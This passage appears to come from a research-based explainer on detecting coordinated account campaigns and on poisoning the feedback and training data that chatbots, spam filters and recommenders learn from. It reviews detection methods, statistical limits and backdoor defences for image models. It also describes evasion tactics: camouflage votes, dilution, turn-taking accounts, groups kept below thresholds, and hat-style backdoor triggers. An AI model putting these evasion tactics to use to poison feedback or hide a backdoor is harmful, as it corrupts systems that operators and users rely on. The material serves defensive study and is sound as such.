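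Facebook kept the real limits secret, but the researchers give an example in which the forbidden pattern is 20 users Liking the same five Pages, with their Likes on each Page falling within a week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could use all of them to Like four Pages. After that, at most 19 of those accounts could Like any further Page in the same week without completing the pattern. Waiting months before moving to another Page would not help, because the earlier Likes still count.

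The researchers tested the system on up to 10.4 billion Likes. Staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that it had caught in February 2013, and all 22 were deceitful. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions that pressed Like from real people's accounts, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Facebook deleted some of these users' recent Likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month. Nobody knows the true number of campaigns, so this check doesn't show how many groups the system missed. In a test with planted attacks, the system had trouble finding those just large enough to meet its limits.

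*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents SynchroTrap, which extended the idea to actions that a user can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. As in the five-account example, two actions match if they involve the same object and occur within a set window, such as an hour. The object can be a Page or an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. SynchroTrap adds up the matches over a period such as a week, computes Jaccard similarity, and groups the accounts.

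In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. Where older detectors were available for comparison, they had missed more than 70% of these accounts. The low error rate depended partly on ignoring groups of fewer than 200 accounts. Facebook's staff chose this minimum because almost all accounts in larger groups proved to be malicious. Forty users could degrade a video recommender for everybody else, but a group that small would fall below the minimum.

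Cao and colleagues think accounts in a campaign act at around the same time for economic reasons. Customers order a certain number of Likes by a deadline, and attackers rent machines by the hour. An attacker who can wait is harder to catch. The researchers prove an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without detection, but with one-hour windows over a week the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to reassure an operator.

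### Dense groups and camouflage

Campaign accounts can also hide among ordinary votes. If A and B each add six votes on unrelated answers, they still share three votes, but their Jaccard similarity falls from 0.75 to 3/(10 + 9 − 3) = 0.19. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues) calls this camouflage and notes that hijacked accounts are even harder to detect, because their owners' honest activity already provides it.

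The method searches for a dense subgraph, a set of accounts and items with unusually many links between them. Accounts A to D and the three village answers make seven nodes with 12 votes, or about 1.7 votes per node. Extra votes on other answers do not change that figure. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follower links, the method found a group of over 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

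The density calculation in the example ignores time, so it includes D, the possible weekend visitor. Popular items cause a similar problem, since thousands of honest users may vote on the same few answers. Giving less weight to votes on popular items reduces this problem.

### From retweets to feedback logs

A mail service can apply these methods almost directly, because one newsletter reaches thousands of people and their spam reports all concern the same sender. A coding assistant could treat a recommended software package as the item and compare which accounts reject it.

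Coordinated accounts are harder to find in chatbot records because chatbots usually write a new answer for each user, so two accounts may never rate the same text. The operator has to decide which answers or prompts count as the same item. Pacheco and colleagues faced this problem with images of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, which people had cropped or brightened before posting. They reduced each image to a coarse summary of its colours, treated images with the same summary as one item, and found three groups with 315 accounts in total. A chatbot operator could sort answers into categories by subject and claim. If the categories are as broad as "medicine", unrelated patients will match, and if they are very narrow, coordinated accounts can avoid matching by rewording their prompts.

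An operator can make up for some of this with evidence that outsiders cannot see:

| Evidence | Suspicious pattern | Innocent explanation | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, prompts and reports, with times | The same votes in the same hour | One news story | Operator |
| Account age | Many accounts created on one day | A school class signs up | Operator; researchers too if profiles are public |
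| Payment | One card pays for many accounts | An employer pays for its staff | Operator, for paid accounts |
| Device and browser cookies | One browser uses many accounts | A library computer | Operator |
| IP address | Many accounts share a few addresses | A university or mobile network | Operator |
| Public posts that ask people to vote | A call with a list of targets | An open protest | Anyone who finds them |

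IP addresses can provide strong evidence of coordination. Cao and colleagues plotted a week of photo uploads by 450 accounts that advertised diet pills, and the accounts switched together among a small set of addresses. Uploads by 450 ordinary users came from far more addresses and at scattered times. But a few addresses on Facebook served more than 100,000 active users a day, so a shared address alone is weak evidence of coordination.

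An account with clean identity evidence can still be part of a coordinated attack. If a malicious browser extension casts a vote, the vote can come from the owner's usual device and connection, and from an account with years of honest use. An operator who automatically trusts old, paid accounts would trust these accounts too.

Outside researchers can rarely check an operator's conclusions because they lack most of these records. But they may see evidence missing from them, such as a forum post with instructions on which answers to vote down.

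### Several kinds of action

A campaign may coordinate one kind of action and vary the rest. For instance, its accounts might all report the same newsletter but rate different chatbot answers. The system's operator can build a separate network for each kind of action, merge these networks into one, or keep them as connected layers of a multiplex network.

Merging the layers is simple, but Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that attackers can exploit it by dilution. They perform many irrelevant actions that match those of random users, which hides their real group among accidental links. The researchers' method keeps the layers apart at first. It builds on a formula in which an item shared by n accounts adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between any two of them. An answer that only two accounts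 rated adds 1, and one that 1,001 accounts rated adds 0.001. The method also gives gradually less weight to two actions the further apart they are in time, which avoids the sharp cutoff of a time window. It outperformed earlier methods on labelled data.

In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) used two Twitter datasets to compare ways of combining networks built from different kinds of action. Merging the networks could lose many of the communities found in them separately, but a method designed for layered networks kept nearly all of them and found others. The strictest option, which requires accounts to coordinate in every kind of action, finds only the most tightly coordinated accounts.

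Coordination is also hard to detect on video platforms, because users copy one another for fun. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, studied 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before Germany's 2024 European election. They built separate layers for music, speech, images, descriptions and hashtags. Different layers contained different groups, including accounts with similar usernames that were active only around the election. But popular music can link videos about unrelated subjects. Matching can also miss real copies, because when someone downloads a video and uploads it again, it gets a new music identifier even though it sounds the same.

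### Accounts that change their habits

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) instead compares each account with its own past. It represents a Twitter account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a retweet and p for a reply. It splits the string into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, then measures how much each session differs from the one before. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change by similar amounts, though patterns differed between campaigns.

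The researchers trained a classifier on these changes and compared it with three methods that look for similar behaviour. The F1 score combines the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated with the share of coordinated accounts that the method finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Average F1 on 32 influence campaigns | F1 on a botnet that used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in an account's behaviour | 0.88 | 0.94 |
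| Same retweets | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Same hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Synchronised activity | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The classifier would probably score below 0.88 on a new campaign. Before it judged each account in the tests, it had learned from the rest of the same campaign's accounts, all correctly labelled, and each test contained as many campaign accounts as ordinary ones. In a real log, coordinated accounts are usually a small minority and nobody has labelled any of them. The method could still help an operator who has identified a few members of a campaign find more.

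Ariyarathne and colleagues acknowledge that honest users also change their behavior. This is a serious limitation here because emergent drift can look like coordinated poisoning. If a long-silent account suddenly starts voting every day on medical answers, someone else may have taken it over, or its owner may have become ill.

### Paid people and machine-written text

An organiser who knows these methods can have accounts take turns. Weber and Falzon describe four "cheerleaders" that each repeat every fourth post by a favoured account. Each cheerleader then matches the favoured account but never another cheerleader, so the network is star-shaped. The order of actions can help expose this. In the convention data, one account made 74 of the same retweets as @TrumpWarRoom, a Trump campaign account, each time within ten seconds after it. Accounts voting on chatbot answers have no such leader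 to follow. If forty accounts each vote on a different answer about the same hotel, an operator will see overlap only after grouping the answers by subject.

Hiring real people leaves even less evidence. They have their own phones, connections and histories, and they vary their behaviour without being told to. Wohlert and colleagues cite reports that TikTok users were paid to promote a little-known pro-Russian candidate in Romania's 2024 election. Ariyarathne and colleagues note that some campaigns employ people, which makes coordinated accounts harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. Buying old accounts gives a similar advantage, although an account's behaviour may change abruptly when the new owner takes over. In each case, the accounts still share a target, and often a deadline.

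Language models make it easy to vary the wording of posts. The botnet in the table had 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. Matching accounts by hashtags found only 21% of them, while matching by retweets found practically all of them, because the accounts kept amplifying one another. A detector that compares votes may therefore find a campaign even when its text is too varied for a detector that compares text.

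Software can also make unconnected people look coordinated. Pacheco and colleagues found 404 accounts that had posted the same sequences of hashtags on one day in 2018. The accounts had all used an app called "Backfire Trump", which posted reworded messages about gun deaths on its users' behalf. The researchers also warn about share buttons on news sites, which give every reader the same sentence to post.

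An AI assistant may have this effect on a much larger scale. If a thousand customers each ask the same assistant to write a complaint about a late parcel, many of the complaints will probably share a structure and some phrases. The evidence is still indirect. Iannucci and colleagues observe that wide use of language models makes automated and human activity harder to tell apart. Qiu and colleagues found that users' messages became less varied after some GPT releases, but this finding concerned ideas rather than wording.

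An operator can give little weight to an assistant's stock phrases, as it would to popular answers. This protects honest customers who had help with their writing, but it also makes a campaign harder to detect if its accounts use the same assistant.

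## When can coordination be told from coincidence and shared events?

A search for dense groups in a coordination network will find one even if nobody has organised anything. Accounts that vote alike are evidence of coordination only if independent accounts would rarely do the same. To estimate how often this would happen, researchers use a null model, a statistical description of what the records would look like if accounts acted independently.

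Comparing two accounts with a null model gives a p-value, the probability that an independent pair would look at least as similar. This is not the probability that the pair is uncoordinated. 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so chance alone would give about 500,000 pairs a p-value below 0.01. Flagging every account in those pairs would flag nearly all the accounts.

### Shuffling who acted on what

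Busy users overlap more by chance than occasional ones. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same hundred answers, all equally popular. Two users who have each rated ten of them will share one on average, and the chance that they share five or more is about 0.07%. Two users who have each rated sixty will share 36 on average. A busy pair that shares 36 has a higher Jaccard similarity than an occasional pair that shares five (36/84 = 0.43, against 5/15 = 0.33), but only the occasional pair's overlap is surprising.

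Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, allow for both activity and popularity. They list every action as an account and an item, keep the column of accounts fixed, and shuffle the column of items. Each account keeps its number of actions and each item keeps its popularity, but who acted on what becomes random. A full shuffle for every comparison would take too long, so in practice they draw items at random in proportion to their popularity. They create B = 100,000 random versions of each pair and count β, the number that are at least as similar as the real pair. Then

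p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

Adding 1 prevents a p-value of zero, and the smallest possible value is about 0.00001.

A fixed cut-off for hashtag similarity would flag many people only because they post a lot. For two equally active accounts, the median similarity under the null model rises from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500, on a scale from 0 to 1. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity near 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. This means that more than 90% of the random versions of the more active pair generated under the null model were at least as similar as the real pair.

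The researchers calculated p-values for the retweets, hashtags and links shared by each pair of accounts. In the version that worked best on average, they multiplied each pair's p-values together, multiplied those products across all of an account's partners, and ranked the accounts by the result. They tested the ranking on nine operations by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The mean was about 0.75, but the results ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one to 0.60 and 0.34 for two Iranian ones. In the operation that scored 0.34, ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than campaign accounts.

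The ranking also leaves out accounts with little activity. Of 699 accounts in one Chinese operation, only 124 had enough retweets, hashtags or links for the method to assess them. An organiser with many accounts could keep them out of the ranking by using each one only a few times.

The shuffle also doesn't account for shared interests, because it preserves how popular an item is overall but not who would care about it. Two strangers with the same rare illness will rate many of the same obscure chatbot answers, and this overlap will look surprising under the null model. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores topics, communities and timing. They also caution that the multiplied values are not true p-values, because the pieces of evidence are not independent. Reviewers can use the values to rank accounts, but not to estimate the chance of a false accusation.

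### Four definitions of chance timing

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) take the items each account acted on as given and test only the timing. Earlier detectors mostly used fixed time windows, but *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou et al., 2026) reports that these have ranged from seconds to weeks, with no consensus on length. Iannucci and colleagues avoid choosing a window. For each item that a pair of accounts shares, they measure the average time between one account's action and the other's next action. They then redraw the timestamps at random 100 times and record how often the average gap is at least as short as the real one. This gives each item a p-value, and they combine the p-values across all the items the pair shares.

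The result depends on how the null model redraws the times, and the researchers compared four versions:

| Null model | How it redraws the times | What can still look suspicious without coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Evenly over the period in which anyone performed that type of action | Daily habits, news, and being active in the same months |
| Uniform-account | Evenly over the account's own active period | Daily habits and news |
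| Account-activity | On the same date, at an hour typical of the account on that weekday | Quick reactions to the same new item |
| Item-virality | From the times at which all accounts acted on the item | Similar personal schedules |

If two nurses on night shift both vote down an answer at three in the morning, the timing looks odd under the two uniform models but not under the account-activity model, which allows for both nurses usually being awake then. If thousands of people vote down an answer within an hour of a news report, they look synchronised under all the models except the item-virality model. None of the four models allows for both personal schedules and bursts of interest.

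### A hidden block of high scores

The next step is to decide whether many slightly suspicious pairs add up to a group. Iannucci and colleagues turn each p-value into a score:

score = −ln p − 1

Independent pairs score 0 on average. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, and one of 0.05 gives 2.0. The researchers then arrange the scores in a table with one row and one column for each account. If the members of a campaign were listed next to one another, their scores would form a square block with a higher average than the rest of the table. The operator does not know the right order, so these scores are scattered through the table.

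The signal strength, μ (mu), is the average score inside the block. In the researchers' model, a signal of 0.5 means that about 14% of coordinated pairs have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5% of independent pairs. If 100 of 10,000 accounts coordinate at this strength, about 670 coordinated pairs fall below 0.05, along with 2.5 million independent ones, so no single pair is good evidence of coordination. However, a test can use the fact that the coordinated pairs all involve the same 100 accounts.

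Whether a test can detect the block depends on μ, the number of accounts n, and the size of the group k. There are two limits:

theoretical limit = the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)) and √2 · n/k²

practical limit = the smaller of √n/(k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1))

Detection is "impossible" below the theoretical limit, however much computing power a method uses. It is "hard" between the theoretical and practical limits, and "easy" above the practical limit, where a fast test succeeds. One fast test checks for a dominant pattern in the table (its largest eigenvalue), which gives the first term of the practical limit. The other adds up all the scores, which gives the second term.

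For n = 10,000 accounts and a group of k = 100, the theoretical limit is √(2 ln(100)/99) ≈ 0.31 and the practical limit is 100/99 ≈ 1.01. A signal of 0.5 lies between the two, so the group is hard to find. In principle, a computer could find it by adding up the scores for every possible set of 100 accounts, but there are about 10²⁴² such sets.

Combining evidence from several types of action can make coordination easier to detect. If the same accounts coordinate equally strongly in M independent types of action, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the signal by √M. With five types, a signal of 0.5 rises to 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.12, which is above the practical limit, so the group becomes easy to detect.

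Small groups are much harder to find, as the limits for 10,000 accounts show:

| Coordinated accounts | Theoretical limit | Practical limit | Coordinated pairs with p below 0.05 at the practical limit | Practical limit per type, with five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 62% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 23% | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.03 |

The forty users who could degrade a video recommender for everyone else were 1% of a sample of 4,000. For a group of that size, the practical limit is about 1.6, so roughly a third of its pairs would need p-values below 0.05, but a campaign can do damage with less visible coordination than that.

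The names of the three regimes slightly overstate the mathematical results. "Impossible" means that for every test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 0.34. For groups smaller than √n, "hard" means only that the two fast tests fail, and a better fast test might exist. "Easy" refers only to detecting that a group exists. An operator who wants to discard the members' votes must also identify them, which is at least as difficult. The formulas are also approximations for large n, and they assume that every pair has a p-value.

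The limits also assume that the null model is correct, and even a small error in it can outweigh the signal from a campaign. Under the account-activity model, pairs of ordinary accounts in a typical dataset scored about 0.005 too high on average. Over 50 million pairs, that error adds 250,000 to the total score, about 35 times the total's standard deviation. A hundred coordinated accounts with a signal of 0.5 add less than 2,500. The error would therefore trigger an alarm based on the total score whether or not there was a campaign.

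### What happened on 26 real operations

Iannucci and colleagues tested the theory on 26 influence operations that Twitter had identified. They divided the data into 199 layers, each covering one operation and either one of seven types of action, such as sharing a link or replying to a post, or all seven combined. For each layer, they measured the signal of the known campaign accounts, used the formulas to predict how easy detection should be, and then searched for the accounts using the dominant pattern in the table. They gave the search the number of accounts to return, but not their identities. The F1 scores below measure how well the search did.

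| Null model | Average signal of campaign pairs | Layers rated easy | Median F1, easy layers | Median F1, hard layers | Median F1, impossible layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 3.43 | 84% | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Uniform-account | 2.57 | 81% | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Account-activity | 0.73 | 54% | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Item-virality | 0.37 | 36% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The results closely matched the predictions. The search found many of the accounts in the easy layers and almost none in the others. On reposts of the same post, the best version reached a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.34 for the earlier time-aware method by Iannucci and colleagues, though the evaluations were not identical. But the researchers needed the labels to measure the signal. An operator facing a new shift knows neither μ nor k, and can only calculate which kinds of campaign a search would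 probably miss.

The experiment also shows that a dense cluster is not proof of a campaign. Nearly every group the researchers found was denser than the groups the same search returned after they had shuffled the scores. Under the account-activity model, 51 layers were rated impossible. In 47 of them, a search that was not given the campaign's size found a significantly dense group. The median F1 of these groups was zero, so although they were real features of the data, they were usually not the campaign.

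Combining all seven types of action made this problem worse. Depending on the null model, 4% to 22% of the accounts in the typical group belonged to the known operation. The rest were control accounts, ordinary users chosen for comparison. These groups were 1.5 to 3.8 times as strongly synchronised as the operation. Some of the groups may have been fans or activists, or campaigns that Twitter had not labelled. An operator who removed the most synchronised group first would usually have removed the wrong people.

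Combining types of action made detection easier in theory. Under the item-virality model, 18 of the 26 operations (69%) were easy with all types together, compared with 36% of all layers. But the gain was smaller than √7, because the typical pair shared items in only about 1.3 of the seven types, and different members of an operation coordinated in different ways. Every operation that was easy with all types combined was already easy in at least one type alone. Actual recovery was worse on the combined data than on the easy single types. An operator who has one revealing type of action may lose information by mixing it with six uninformative ones.

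### Explaining away the campaign

The average signals in the table show that a null model allowing for more innocent causes wrongly flags fewer ordinary users but also removes more of the evidence against a campaign. Under the item-virality model, campaign pairs had almost the same p-values as independent accounts, and half of the layers had no measurable signal.

One reason is that a campaign helps create the burst that the model compares it with. If only two accounts share a link, the item-virality model can redraw their times only from the two real times. The random gap is then either zero or equal to the real gap, never longer, so the p-value is always 1. Many links and posts in the data had exactly two users, partly because the researchers had only a sample of ordinary accounts.

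This weakness would be serious in a feedback log. Small groups have the most influence on subjects that few other people rate, such as a village restaurant. If a campaign casts most of the votes on such a subject, its own schedule becomes the "normal" pattern of interest in the null model, so its coordination no longer stands out. The shuffle by Silva and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, because they estimate an item's popularity from data that include the campaign's actions. An operator could estimate the normal pattern from earlier records or from accounts it has good reason to trust, but a new subject has no earlier records.

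The simplest null models recovered the most campaign accounts, but Iannucci and colleagues suspect that their data make this result misleading. They had complete histories of the campaign accounts, some covering years, but at most 100 posts from each control account on the chosen dates. The uniform-account model spreads an account's actions over its active period, so a five-minute gap between two accounts' actions looks extraordinary if the accounts were active for three years, but much less so if they have only two days of records. The model may therefore have identified campaign accounts partly because their records were longer.

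### Comparison with real users

Researchers can measure independent behaviour in real people who discussed the same subject at the same time, instead of simulating it. Measuring it this way changed the conclusion in a dispute about whether governments coordinate their influence operations with one another. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states, including between Cuba and Venezuela and between Russia and Iran.

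Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested the claim with control accounts. They first drew networks of states, in which some links looked strong. For example, accounts from Qatar's operation and from a joint Egyptian and Emirati one seemed to have a relationship in both retweets and replies. The researchers then calculated how much of each campaign account's activity went to the other state's accounts, and how much of those accounts' output it engaged with. They did the same for ordinary users from the same discussions and tested whether the campaign accounts tended to score higher. They also compared pairs of accounts in this way for similarities such as shared links and hashtags.

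None of the 197 tests found a significant difference. For Qatar and the Egyptian-Emirati operation, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so ordinary users in these discussions interacted about as much. People in neighbouring countries who care about the same regional conflict will naturally reply to one another.

The result removes the evidence for coordination between the states but does not prove that they acted separately. Pantè and colleagues had controls for only some known operations, and they note that selecting ordinary users by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow. If some controls belonged to undiscovered campaigns, real coordination would also look normal in the comparison.

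### Where the labels come from

Most of this evidence rests on the same collection. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 operations that Twitter had removed and adds 303,000 control accounts. For each day a campaign account used a hashtag, the researchers looked for other accounts that used it that day and collected up to 100 of their posts from that date.

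Both the campaign labels and the control labels have weaknesses. Twitter could label only the accounts it had caught, so campaigns that hid better are missing. A detector that performs well on these data may mainly be good at finding the kinds of campaign Twitter could already detect. The control group may also contain undetected campaigns, because the researchers labelled everyone outside the operation as ordinary. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a spammer promoting cryptocurrencies under a popular hashtag. If a detector correctly flagged the spammer's accounts, they would be counted as false positives.

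The error rates may not apply to feedback on a chatbot, spam filter or recommender. The people running the Twitter accounts mostly wanted others to see their messages, so they had to post, repost and use hashtags in public. People who want to change a model can vote privately, and they may need only a few votes if the subject is obscure. The mathematics of hidden blocks applies to any table of scores, but we can't tell from the Twitter results how strong the signal would be in a log of votes.

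Fake product reviews are the closest thing to labelled examples of feedback poisoning. For *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024), assistants watched private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds in return for five-star reviews. The paper compares about 1,500 products identified this way with 2,714 competing products. These labels do not depend on Amazon's filters, so they include sellers Amazon had not caught.

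Products with bought reviews tended to share reviewers because their sellers recruited from the same limited pool. A classifier that used only these connections reached an AUC of 0.89, correctly identifying 80% of the products with bought reviews and 84% of the competing products. A seller can change the wording or timing of reviews fairly easily, but finding new reviewers for every product is harder. However, the labels are for whole products, not individual reviews, and some of the competing products may also have had reviews bought elsewhere.

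Other researchers have labelled individual reviews. *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017) counts a review as deceptive only if its author was a known deceptive reviewer and the product had appeared in a request for such reviews. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (2018), used Yelp's spam filter and Amazon's helpfulness votes as labels, and measured how the suspected fakes affected a recommender. The suspected fakes shifted predicted ratings by 0.05 to 0.15 points on average, whereas simulated attacks in earlier studies had shifted them by 0.5 to 1.5. Simulations may therefore exaggerate the typical harm. But Yelp's filter may have missed the most skilful fakes, in which case the real effect was larger.

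Researchers studying systems that learn from votes still mostly create the attackers themselves. *SemanticShield* (2025), a study of attacks on recommenders, added fake users to public datasets, equal to 1% of the real users. *LLM Hypnosis*, the chatbot study with the imaginary "wag", mainly used poisoned fractions of 10%, 30% and 40% to balance realism and statistical power. No one appears to have published a log of chatbot votes in which a real poisoning campaign is labelled.

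Even a complete public log does not solve this problem. Community Notes, a system on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, publishes all its ratings, which numbered 126.9 million by January 2025. A note becomes visible only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) had to simulate attackers to study manipulation of this system. Their 100 simulated accounts first rated other notes to appear to hold a wide range of views, and could then all support one chosen note. The researchers estimated that fewer than ten well-placed ratings could make up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes visible.

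This attack is hard to detect by comparing accounts, because its accounts have deliberately different histories and may share only the target. In the timing test by Iannucci and colleagues, a pair that shares a single item can score at most 3.62, but ten accounts among 10,000 would need an average score of about 11 to reach the practical limit. X has added defences against the attack and also checks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes.

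### Evidence beyond similarity

Better null models can rule out particular innocent explanations, but similar behaviour alone is not always enough to identify its cause. Couture (2026) proves this in *Telling coordination from coincidence* for a broad class of measures that predict a group's behaviour from its past. If an unrecorded common cause and direct influence between members leave the same pattern over time, these measures give the same result for both. Telling them apart requires recording the common cause or intervening.

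Couture illustrates the second option with recordings of zebrafish in light and in darkness. The measured effect of interaction was 0.023 for pairs and 0.089 for groups of three in the light, and zero in the dark. An operator cannot switch off a campaign's private chat, but it can change what people react to. If it corrects an answer for a random half of users, those who sincerely objected to the error should mostly stop downvoting the answer, while accounts working through a list of targets may continue. Organised but sincere users would also stop, so the test detects fixed instructions better than it detects organisation.

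Checking a group on new records is simpler. A search through millions of pairs will turn up some that look alike by chance, but most of these similarities should disappear in the next month's records. If the same forty accounts still act together on new subjects, coincidence is a poor explanation. A shared interest could still explain the behavior, and the operator can test this by comparing the accounts with other users who have the same interest.

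Traces of common control are stronger evidence because they do not depend on what the accounts rated. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) examined the apps that accounts in 43 operations used to post on Twitter. One family of 48 apps, each named "erased" plus a number, appeared in campaigns linked to 12 countries or regions. The researchers think it was probably a posting service that different clients rented. The apps' daily activity was almost uncorrelated (0.02), so a search for synchronised timing would probably have missed the connection.

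A shared app can still be misleading evidence of coordination. When Pote and colleagues authorised a game called RoundYearFun on a test account, the game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notification. Its players could have looked like members of a campaign, as could Facebook users with malicious browser extensions. Even so, adding app data to a detector improved its results modestly but consistently. X no longer provides these data to outsiders, so only the platform can now use them this way.

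## Can the training data or the model show that a shift was planted?

Comparing accounts fails when a campaign's members have little in common except their target. The operator can then examine the votes or messages before the system learns from them, or the model afterward. Both can reveal a change, and sometimes which votes or messages caused it, but they contain little evidence of why people sent them.

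### One mixture, several causes

Suppose 20% of the people who rate a chatbot's answers about a new diet approve of them, and a week later 26% do. Let P describe how the earlier raters vote and Q how an additional group votes. If the group casts a share α of all votes, the operator's data follow the mixture

(1 − α) P + α Q

With 20% approval in P, 100% in Q and α = 0.074, total approval is 0.926 × 0.20 + 0.074 × 1 ≈ 26%. The extra votes could come from a firm the diet's inventor hired, or from people who tried the diet and liked it. The mixture is the same in both cases, because P, Q and α describe only which votes people cast and how many. A test that uses only the pooled votes therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, however many votes it has.

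The operator can't identify the cause of a shift from the pooled votes alone. It must also either assume that attackers' data differ from honest data in a particular way or use records of who cast each vote.

### Hats, tennis balls and the strongest feature

The same problem arises with photos, which contain far more detail than votes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photos of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these photos tended to label photos of other things "cat" if they included a hat. Anyone checking the cat photos in the training data would have found them correctly labelled, including the ones with hats.

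An attacker may not even have to alter the data. Models trained on the original ImageNet associate tennis balls so strongly with the label "tennis ball" that adding one to another photo can change the answer. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They identify an assumption behind each family of existing defences, and a way for it to fail:

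| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model | The attacker knows the defence and designs examples that blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a known shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good predictions | Accuracy depends on features that few examples contain |

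Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples contain it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photo of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a model's recognition of that breed, while one more photo with grass in it changes little. A successful backdoor has to be strong in this sense at some value of k, the number of training examples containing the trigger, because the model responds to the trigger only after the attack. If a natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better backdoor, so the researchers see no reason why a defence should then pick out the planted one.

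They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, in four steps:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the pictures.
2. Estimate how much the presence of each picture in the training set raises or lowers the models' scores on every other picture.
3. Search for groups of pictures that raise one another's scores the most. An exact search would take too long, so a program starts with random groups and swaps pictures in and out while this improves the total.
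4. Remove the 10% of pictures that appear most often in these groups, then train a new model on the rest.

In one attack, 1.5% of the pictures had a trigger and a false label. Without a defence, the model correctly classified only 19.9% of test pictures with the trigger. The defence raised this to 85.1%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. With the defence, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was above 83% in all eight attacks tested. An older method based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better in six of them, but reached only 71% accuracy in one attack that used correctly labelled pictures.

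Removing 10% of the pictures to eliminate the 1.5% that were poisoned means that at least 85% of the removed pictures were clean. The removal reduced the image model's accuracy only slightly. On a chatbot, the same rule would discard many honest people's votes, probably including those on obscure subjects, where each vote has more effect.

The assumption initially failed in an attack that poisoned 5% of the pictures. A random half of the data contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero and separated poisoned pictures from clean ones with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% samples raised the AUC to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the failure because they had planted the triggers themselves, but an operator would not know which pictures to check.

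### What a drift detector measures

Many systems that learn from a stream of data use a drift detector to decide when to retrain. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the statistical properties of the data, or in the relationship between the inputs and their labels. On a mail service, the first happens when people start receiving more newsletters, and the second when they start reporting as spam newsletters they used to accept.

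Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, review more than a dozen detectors, most of which monitor a model's errors. One of them, STEPD, compares the error rate in a recent window with the rate in an older one. The basic test is

z = (e₂ − e₁) / √[e(1 − e)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where e₁ and e₂ are the older and recent error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples, and e is the error rate in both windows together.

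Suppose a spam filter disagreed with its users on 100 of 2,000 older messages (5%) and on 20 of the latest 200 (10%). Then e is 0.055 and z is 2.97, which a small correction in STEPD lowers to 2.81. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 0.5% of the time, so the detector would probably signal drift.

The ten extra disagreements that trigger the alarm could come from ten subscribers who have lost interest in a newsletter, or from ten accounts that a rival hired to report it. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that existing detectors measure how much two sets of data differ but don't analyse what the new data contain.

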